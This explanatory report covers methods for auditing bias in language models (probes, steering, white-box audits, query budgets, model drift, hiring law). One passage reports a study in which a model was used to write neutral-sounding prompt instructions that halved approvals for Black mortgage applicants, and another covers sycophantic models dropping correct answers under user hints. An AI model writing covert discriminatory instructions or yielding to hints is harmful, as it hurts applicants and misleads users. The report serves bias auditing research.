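The simplest way to find gender in the activations is to run many texts about women and many about men through the model, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per text, averaging 3 and 1 for women and 1 and 2 for men. The difference, (2, −1), is called a direction. Multiplying each of a text's numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results gives a score, which is 5 for the average text about women and 0 for the average text about men. The calculation is the same for a real layer, which has thousands of numbers.

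The auditor can also add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model processes a job application, then let the remaining layers run as usual. Researchers call this steering. If the model rejects the applicant with the change but not without it, its decision depends on what the auditor changed.

The score shows that information about gender is present in the model, and steering tests whether that information affects the model's decision. A model that reads "Jennifer" and later writes "she" must have kept track of gender, but this doesn't show that gender affected its decision to shortlist her.

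### How much text a linear probe needs

A scoring rule like the one above is a linear probe. Unlike a behavioural probe, it tests a model's activations rather than its answers. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) tried such probes on six open models for gender, race, religion and age. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random text from one group above a random text from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When every sentence named a group, with a word such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000 for every model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences named a group, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

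Most of that fall is simple arithmetic. Take one text from each group. If at least one of them mentions the attribute, a good probe can put them in the right order. If neither does, it has to guess. When a share α of the texts mention the attribute, the best possible AUC is therefore about

A = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

which is 0.755 for 30%. The real probes fell slightly short because they had learned from a limited sample. A more complex classifier can't get around this limit, because the missing information is not in the text.

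The same theory gives the number of texts an auditor needs, beyond those used to build the probe. For an 80% chance of detecting the signal at the 5% level, it is about

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² / [3 × (A − 0.5)²]

The auditor needs about 32 texts if 30% mention the attribute, 230 if 10% do, and 870 if 5% do. These figures assume the two groups' activations are far apart. If their averages differ by only one standard deviation, the auditor needs about 2,700 texts when 10% mention the attribute. With 100 texts of which 5% mention it, even a good probe has only about a one in five chance of finding anything. Hai and Li say an auditor who finds nothing in such a sample should report the result as "underpowered", not as "unbiased".

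Hai and Li also warn against ranking models by their scores on sentences that all name a group. Any separation above about four standard deviations gives an AUC of almost exactly 1, so GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5 7B both scored 1.000, even though GPT-2 XL separated young from elderly people by about 40 standard deviations and Qwen2.5 7B separated men from women by about 8. Hai and Li suggest comparing the separations themselves, or scores from the same mixture of texts. Those comparisons still rank models by how sharply they distinguish groups, not by how unfairly they treat those groups. For example, paraphrasing the sentences in more natural language roughly halved the separations, but that doesn't mean it halved the bias.

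A direction can also capture more than the concept it is named after. When Hai and Li applied their gender probes to sentences that mentioned only a profession, the probes separated male-dominated from female-dominated jobs with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. The test covered only 16 professions, but the result means that steering a model towards "female" may also steer it towards "nurse".

### Early steering and its side effects

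Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure such side effects. Its researchers had used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of directions, called features, and had labelled each by the kind of text that activated it. They chose 29 features related to social bias and politics, steered the model with each one at strengths from −20 to 20, and gave it multiple-choice tests of bias and general knowledge.

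Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 changed the answers without doing much harm to the model's knowledge, and this range was the same for all 29 features. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Even within it, the effects were hard to predict. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while one about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Two features related to neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested. But in a small comparison, ordinary prompt instructions worked about as precisely as steering.

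Later researchers have moved from multiple-choice tests to decisions about people, and often compute a direction from contrasting texts instead of looking for a labelled feature. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, for example, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) searched four layers of Google's Gemma 3 12B for a feature that tracked race and found none, but the average difference between Black and White applicants' activations strongly affected the model's decisions.

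Tripathy and Buckmann audited a model using 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications. It approved 27.3% of applicants with White-sounding names and 27.1% of those with Black-sounding names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, with 12 favoring the White-sounding name and 10 the Black-sounding name. By the usual standards, the model passed the audit. The researchers then took 32 approved applications with White-sounding names and, at a middle layer, added the average difference in activations between the two racial groups, multiplied by up to 40. Nearly all the approvals became rejections. Steering in the opposite direction had little effect, and in Qwen2.5 14B the pattern reversed.

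This shows that the model can respond to the racial difference, but not that it does so for any real applicant. The difference was only about 1% as large as the activations, so multiplying it by 40 creates a disturbance that no name would cause. As a check, the researchers steered with differences between names of the same race. This flipped far fewer decisions, but those differences were much smaller, so they disturbed the model less.

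A further experiment is more worrying because it changed only the prompt. The researchers had another model write instructions that would lower approvals for Black applicants without asking for discrimination. One instruction was to look for careers and neighbourhoods like those of the lender's most reliable past customers. It mentioned neither race nor names. With this instruction, the tested model approved 15.6% of White applicants and 7.8% of Black applicants across 500 new pairs. A lender could plausibly write something similar, and an audit of the original prompt would not have revealed the risk.

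### A white-box audit of four kinds of decision

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, avoid such extreme changes by basing the strength of steering on the model's behaviour. A white-box audit uses a model's internals, unlike a black-box audit, which uses only inputs and outputs. They find a gender direction from sentences containing gendered language, giving more weight to those that the model associates strongly with one gender. They then scale the direction so that −1 corresponds roughly to text the model treats as fully masculine and 1 to text it treats as fully feminine.

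To audit a decision, they remove explicit mentions of gender from the application and cancel whatever signal remains along the direction. They then add the direction back at 11 strengths from −1 to 1, record the model's decision each time, and fit a straight line through the results. The slope is the model's sensitivity to gender. For race, they use a direction based on sentences in African American English and their equivalents in mainstream English.

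One study tested small open models on simulated trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis. In admissions and diagnosis, both steering and input changes found little bias, which suggests that steering doesn't find bias everywhere. The two methods gave different results for credit scoring and trials. With Llama 3.1 8B, changing the stated gender on 1,000 loan applications moved the average probability of a "bad" credit rating by 0.7 percentage points, while steering gave a sensitivity of 5.1 points, with men rated worse.

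To find out whether this reflected a real risk, Cyberey and colleagues went back to ordinary inputs. They left gender unstated and gave the applicants first names, using US birth records to measure how strongly each name was associated with one sex. The table shows how much worse men did than women, in percentage points. A negative figure means women did worse.

| Model | Stated gender | Most strongly gendered names | Steering |
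|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −1.1 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

Steering predicted the direction of the name effect in all four models, including Fin-Llama3, where the test that stated the gender had indicated the opposite direction. This is good evidence that steering can find a bias that one kind of input test misses. It is weaker evidence of the bias's size, because a slope measures the change from neutral to one end of the scale and so isn't strictly comparable with a gap between two groups. The name effect also depended heavily on which names the researchers included. For Llama, it fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points when they added names that were about 90% male or female, so the most strongly gendered names may differ from the others in more than gender.

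The largest result came from the trials, where the only evidence was something the defendant had said. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, switching the dialect changed the conviction rate by 2.9 points, while steering gave a sensitivity of 19.7 points against Black defendants. But a race direction drawn from a different set of texts gave only 4.6 points. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than White ones. Cyberey and colleagues point out that their two directions agreed on who was disadvantaged, while the two input tests disagreed. But two directions can share the same error, and the researchers ran the check with names for credit scoring and not for the trials. The trial result is a reason to investigate Saul-7B, but it can't be treated as a measurement of the model's bias until someone finds a realistic input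 that produces the larger gap.

The researchers also tested for side effects. Steering changed the influence of factors such as credit history and savings by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07. This addresses much of the concern raised by the Claude experiments, at least for the financial details. The gender direction may still contain stereotypes about personality or work, since the sentences used to find it were written to include them.

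### Whether one mechanism explains many cases

The most ambitious argument for internal evidence is that it could let an auditor generalize from a single case. If the same mechanism caused a biased shortlist, a biased loan decision and a biased diagnosis, an auditor who understood it in one task could predict the bias in the other two without running thousands of tests. But someone would first have to show that the mechanism operates in all three.

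In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) identified 500 directions inside Gemma 2B, a small Google model, that represented race in university admissions decisions. They then replaced each applicant's values along these directions with the average for all races. This reduced racial differences by 58% in admissions and by 63% in hiring, a task they had not used to find the directions.

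The correction failed when the same admissions details appeared as a bulleted list, and the model's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the correction reduced the differences, but so did averaging all the activations at that layer, which means the race directions had no special role. In Llama 3.2 3B, the correction didn't carry over to any of the new settings. The hiring and admissions prompts that worked for Gemma had almost identical wording, which may explain the success just as well as a shared mechanism would.

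The best evidence for a shared mechanism concerns a different kind of bias. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that abandon a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example when the user says "I think the answer is B." They looked for the responsible attention heads, which are components that move information from one part of a text to another. In three models, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, across four kinds of hint. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In two models, they also left out one kind of hint when choosing the heads, and the chosen heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the answers that hint had changed.

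These heads predicted cases that played no part in the discovery, which is the right test. But in a larger Qwen model, the effect involved many more heads, and the heads had only a modest role when models answered in their own words instead of choosing an option.

Other results are less encouraging. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that probes built for one cue-induced bias detected related ones fairly well in a Qwen model, with an average AUC of 0.79, but barely beat guessing in a Llama model, at 0.55. Mechanisms can differ even within a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same tasks, and the mechanism found for each variant also worked for the other in only 43 pairs.

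Steering that seems to work across tasks can also wrongly suggest a shared mechanism. In *CogBias* (2026), directions found for one family of cognitive biases worked almost as well on other families. But they did not clearly outperform unrelated directions, so steering may simply have disturbed the model.

Like a behavioural finding, an internal one therefore needs testing across jobs, formats, wordings and models. It also needs testing against random changes of the same size. It can still hide opposite effects like those for truck drivers and nurses, because the sensitivity that Cyberey and colleagues report is an average over applications.

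Some biases may have no common mechanism. Arcuschin and colleagues took three attributes that had each produced a hidden bias in only one task and tested each in the other two tasks. Better English also affected decisions outside its original task, but formal writing and fluent Spanish seemed to matter only for particular tasks or models.

### Using internal evidence to choose tests

These methods can at least narrow down what to test. An auditor can't try every name, dialect and turn of phrase that might suggest gender. For Llama's credit decisions, an auditor who changed only the stated gender would have found almost nothing and stopped there. The steering result gave the researchers a reason to try names, which revealed a gap. Used this way, steering suggests possible biases, and staged tests using matched pairs on new cases confirm or reject them.

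Internal findings can be useful as leads even if they are often wrong, which is a good reply to the objection that they don't generalise. This works only if the auditor doesn't stop looking when an internal signal is weak. The correction that Karvonen and Marks built from internal directions still worked on realistic prompts, but they knew this only because they tested it on such prompts.

Internal tools don't always supply better leads, either. Wang and colleagues gave their auditing agent three of them, including one that steered the model towards honesty. All three helped the agent find the planted race bias, but the honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias. The agent already found the age bias least often, so that was where it most needed another source of evidence.

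## What it takes to audit many models and uses

An auditor has to test each lead, wherever it comes from, and each test covers only one combination of group, task, format, language and model version. Suppose an auditor wants to compare seven combinations of race and gender with an eighth, in the 98 occupations that *Automating inequality?* covered, using three audit formats, ten languages and 14 models. That makes 7 × 98 × 3 × 10 × 14 = 288,120 comparisons. If 14.2% of matched pairs flip, as in the reconstructed loan example, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes about 1,240 pairs per comparison, or a total of about 357 million pairs.

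A large company might be able to afford that. But the list covers only hiring, with one wording per format and one way of signalling each group. People also keep finding new uses for the models, and developers would replace many of the 14 models before the auditor had analysed the results. So an auditor has to choose what to leave out.

### The price of correction

Testing more combinations also makes each test more expensive. Under the Bonferroni correction, the sample for each comparison grows by a factor of

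(z + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)²

where z is the value that a result must reach under the stricter threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For the 36 comparisons that Vohra and Ravikiran planned, z is 3.20, and the factor is 4.04² / 2.80², or about 2.1.

| Comparisons | Threshold for each | z needed | Sample for each, relative to a single comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 | 1.0 |
| 36 | 0.14% | 3.20 | 2.1 |
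| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.06 | 3.1 |
| 288,120 | 0.00002% | 5.23 | 4.7 |

The 36 comparisons would therefore take about 93,000 pairs instead of 45,000. An auditor who applied the correction without enlarging the sample would have about a 35% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, instead of 80%.

Broad audits need so many cases mainly because they make so many comparisons. The correction adds less, as the slow rise in the last column shows. Going from 36 comparisons to 1,000 increases the sample needed for each by about half, but multiplies the number of comparisons by 28. An auditor can keep the correction small by naming a few important comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory, to be confirmed later on new cases.

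### Spending a fixed number of queries

Suppose an auditor can test 200,000 matched pairs and wants to check 400 combinations of job and group. Dividing the pairs equally gives each combination 500. If the model has a true gap of 6 percentage points in one combination, and 14.2% of pairs flip, the auditor has about a 39% chance of detecting that gap after correcting for 400 tests.

Screening first works much better. The auditor uses half the budget to test every combination on 250 pairs, and keeps those whose gap is significant at a lenient 20% level. If few of the gaps are real, about 90 combinations pass. The other half of the budget provides about 1,100 new pairs for each. Because the auditor judges these combinations on the new pairs alone, the correction has to cover only 90 tests. The chance of finding the 6-point gap rises to about 86%.

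Screening does little to help find small gaps. It would drop about half of the combinations with a true gap of 3 points, and the whole procedure would confirm only about one in ten of all combinations with that gap. An equal division would find about one in 50.

Within each combination, new contexts, such as a different job advertisement or wording, usually add more than repeats, just as new templates do. If new contexts cost nothing, the auditor should use each one only once. But someone often has to write and check them, and then the best number of responses per context is about

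√(C × response variance / context variance)

where C is the cost of preparing one context, measured in responses. With the spreads from the template example, 50 points for responses and 5 for contexts, the ratio of the variances is 100. If each context costs as much as 100 responses, the best number is √10,000, or 100. On a budget worth 10,000 responses, the auditor could then afford 50 contexts and would get a standard error of 1.0 point. Nine contexts with 1,000 responses each would cost about the same and give a standard error of 1.7 points.

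Any remaining queries should go where they could change a decision. A gap of 12 points with a margin of error of 3 is clear enough to act on, and a gap of zero with a margin of 1 is probably clear enough to leave alone. A gap of 4 points with a margin of 5 is worth more queries. The number needed depends on how much harm a gap of a given size could do. A hospital may need to detect a 1-point gap in emergency triage, while the maker of a storytelling app may accept missing gaps smaller than 5 points. The hospital's test would need about 25 times as many queries.

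### Choosing each query from the answers so far

An active audit can change after every answer, whereas the screening plan changes only once, halfway through. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) describes an algorithm for such audits, ALeBi, which estimates the largest difference in selection rates between any two groups.

Each query contains one person from each group, and the model's owner reveals only how the decisions differ. For a man and a woman applying for a loan, the answer is 1 if the model approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 if it treats them alike. The auditor starts with a large set of candidate rules, each of which predicts the answer to every possible query. (Ajarra and Basu call these rules "bias probes", although they are mathematical functions and not small tests.)

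ALeBi then draws people's profiles at random from a pool. If all the remaining rules predict the same answer for a profile, the algorithm skips the query, since the answer would rule nothing out. If the rules disagree, it sends the query and discards every rule that predicted wrongly. At the end it picks any remaining rule, calculates the gap from it, and shows the incomes, ages or other features where the gap is largest. An auditor who samples at random needs about four times as many queries to halve the error. With ALeBi, if the set of rules is simple enough, halving the error adds only a roughly fixed number of queries.

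Ajarra and Basu tested the ALeBi algorithm on small models trained on records of criminal defendants, borrowers and students. They report the savings as smaller errors for the same number of queries. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi was generally much more accurate than random sampling or trying to reconstruct the whole model, although reconstruction was sometimes almost exact. On the defendants' records, ALeBi's error was 0.002 percentage points, against 0.005 for an earlier active method. Both errors are far smaller than any gap an auditor would care about, so the improvement had little practical value there. Each query also requires one decision per group, so 1,000 queries about four groups use 4,000 decisions.

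The experiments did not include a language model, and the method would be hard to apply to one. The set of rules has to include one that matches the model's behaviour, which is plausible for a simple credit score but not for a chatbot. The basic algorithm also requires that answers never vary by chance, because one stray answer could eliminate the correct rule.

Ajarra and Basu designed a second version to tolerate some wrong answers, in case an owner falsifies answers to hide a bias. It replaces each query with many similar ones and takes the most common answer. When the owner falsified 40% of the answers, the error on the defendants' records rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 points. But this version needs many more queries. For an audit of up to 1,000 queries, with the settings in their experiments, the formula replaces each query with about 43 if the owner falsifies 10% of answers, and about 1,080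 if the owner falsifies 40%.

Auditors of language models can still borrow the principle of asking only questions to which the remaining explanations predict different answers. Suppose a model favours women for nursing jobs. It may favour women for every job, or only for jobs that women dominate. Testing it on a few hundred résumés for truck driving might show which explanation is right, but another thousand for nursing can't, because both explanations predict the same result there.

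### How quickly results expire

Even a well-planned audit describes only the models that existed at the time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026) shows how much this can matter. It tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on its 24,024 pairs of applicants.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured applicants with White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. It chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. All 13 later models favoured applicants with Black-sounding names. The gap was statistically significant in nine of them, and in seven after a Bonferroni correction. The largest gap was 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

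This is strong evidence that the 14 models differ, but weaker evidence of a trend, because only one model dates from before 2024. The study attributes the change to the training developers use to shape a model's behaviour, but did not test that explanation. Size may matter too, since Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model released four months after Llama 3.1 8B, had no significant racial gap. The results also all come from one prompt.

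An employer who relied on an old audit could have made bias worse. Suppose the employer raised the selection rate for Black applicants by 2.12 points to correct for bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo, then kept that correction after switching to GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini already favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, so the total gap would have been about 2.7 points. In GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, the gap was 0.14 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

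An auditor can check for such a change with a smaller audit than the original. If 5.8% of pairs flip in each model, as they did in GPT-3.5 Turbo, running about 1,200 pairs on both the old and the new model gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 2.7 points. An employer could run this check whenever the vendor changes the model, and pay for a full audit only if the result shifts. The contract should require the vendor to announce model changes so that the employer knows when to run the check.

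### The unit of analysis in law

Legal rules also determine what an auditor measures, and they don't all use the same unit.

| Rule | Unit | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Guidelines (1978) | One job | Impact ratio for each group, with a threshold of 0.8 | EEOC plans to rescind them |
| New York City Local Law 144 (2021) | A screening tool, possibly across many employers | Independent bias audit | In effect since July 2023 |
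| EU AI Act (2024) | An AI system and its intended use | Conformity assessment and continued monitoring | In force, but start date for hiring duties under revision |

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the federal law behind the US guidelines. It covers disparate impact, which occurs when a practice creates an unjustified barrier for a group, even if nobody intended it. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures turn this into the job-by-job test that Bommasani and colleagues applied to pymetrics.

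The US government is abandoning disparate impact as a basis for enforcement. A 2025 executive order directs the EEOC to drop such claims from its work, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department challenged the constitutionality of the EEOC's long-standing interpretation of Title VII, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations effective July 31, but this has little practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

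The EEOC also intends to rescind its version of the guidelines. The agency's agenda listed a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. In October the White House was still reviewing the proposal, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers who rely on the four-fifths rule may want to check whether the EEOC has since issued the final rule.

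None of these steps repeals Title VII. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law's disparate-impact provisions still protect workers from unfair screening by AI. Private lawsuits also continue. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its tools. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

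Such cases may concern employers as well as vendors. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports that the judge has held that Workday can count as an employer because it does screening its clients would otherwise do. But Sarah Bana, who worked on the pymetrics study, told Dunham that the legal exposure lies with the company doing the hiring.

The change in federal policy affects which evidence matters most. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*, the EEOC's plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritizes disparate treatment, where an employer treats someone differently because of a trait such as race. Matched pairs support such a claim better than impact ratios do because they show that changing the name changed the decision. But they don't show intent, which is usually the central question in these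 cases.

New York's law uses a wider unit, since a vendor may give an independent auditor past data from several employers, and the city's example calculation appears to merge all of it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance does not address the difference between merged ratios and ratios for each position. An average pymetrics position has about 2,400 applications, less than 0.06% of the 4.2 million applications in the data. Even a 30-point gap in one such position would change the merged gap by only about 0.02 points. An employer could therefore have a clean audit that contains almost no information about its own jobs.

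The EU AI Act treats systems for recruiting, filtering or evaluating applicants as high-risk by default because of their purpose, so employers and vendors have duties before anyone finds a gap in a particular job. Bommasani and colleagues suggest their job-by-job method could help with risk management under the Act, but the four-fifths threshold comes from US law. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so companies need to check which date now applies.

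### Compliance and access to data

A legal duty to audit produces little evidence if employers can decide that it doesn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found this problem, called "null compliance", with Local Law 144. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, so when one publishes no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it broke the law or decided it was exempt. Counting published audits therefore doesn't measure compliance, and the employers who publish may be those with the best results.

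Researchers can rarely fill the gap themselves. Bommasani and colleagues had access to the pymetrics data until the end of 2025, under an agreement that protected the company's confidential information. They know of no workable way to get similar data from other vendors, and worry that their findings may discourage companies from sharing data. They recommend that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

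Government data would not be a substitute. The EEOC collects yearly demographic figures from companies with at least 100 employees, but these describe the people a company employs, not the applicants its software rejected. Seyfarth Shaw reports that an EEOC proposal would end this collection, the federal government's most comprehensive source of workforce demographics.

Matched pairs avoid much of this difficulty, because the auditor invents the applicants and already knows which group each name signals. Anyone who can buy access to a model can run such a test without an employer's permission. But an outsider has to guess the employer's prompt, cut-off and mix of applicants, and Karvonen and Marks found that a few such details could raise a racial gap from 2 to 11 points. Regulators could help by requiring employers to disclose the prompt and settings to auditors, which they could do without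 revealing any applicant's personal data.

### What an audit report should state

Since no audit covers everything, readers need to know what each one covered. Six details let them judge how far a result applies. The right-hand column applies these requirements to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

| Detail | What the auditor should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The inputs to which the average applies | 6,006 entry-level US job postings, matched to a set of large companies |
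| Unit | What the auditor compared, and at what level | Pairs of identical applicants for the same posting, averaged over all postings |
| Format | The wording, type of answer and settings | One applicant at a time, yes or no, one prompt, temperature 0, reasoning off where possible |
| Detection floor | The smallest effect the audit could reliably find | About 0.3 to 0.7 points, depending on the model |
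| Spread across cases | How much the effect differs between jobs or other cases | No results by type of job |
| Model version | The exact model and the date of the test | 14 named models, with release dates |

The detection floors in the table are calculated from the published number of flipped pairs, before any correction for testing 14 models. By these figures, the study could have missed a racial gap of 0.2 points, but few employers would worry about a gap that small. The missing spread across jobs is a more serious problem, because opposite gaps in different jobs could have cancelled out in the average. The auditor should also state how many comparisons the audit made, including those that found no gap.

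Small auditors may object that these requirements suit companies and universities with large budgets. A charity that tests one chatbot with 200 pairs can't measure the spread across jobs, and publishing a high detection floor makes its findings easy for the vendor to dismiss. If the charity therefore publishes nothing, the public may have only the vendor's audit.

But the charity can meet most of the requirements with information it already has. It knows which job advertisement, prompt and model it used. It can calculate the detection floor in one line of arithmetic, which gives about 7.5 points for 200 pairs of which 14.2% flip. For the spread, it can write "not measured". The charity would then be making a narrow claim that a vendor would find hard to dispute, such as that this model, on this date, favoured men for this job by 12 points. A high floor weakens a finding of no bias much more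 than it weakens a finding of bias, so it limits a vendor that wants to declare its product fair after a small test more than a charity that has found a large gap.

Standard details also make small audits easier to combine. If 20 charities each test a different job with the same format and model version, someone can pool their 4,000 pairs to estimate the average gap and its spread across jobs. A small group may still not know how to choose names or calculate a detection floor. A regulator could help by publishing tested sets of names, job advertisements and a calculator. Vendors would see these materials too, so the regulator would have to withhold some and regularly replace the rest.
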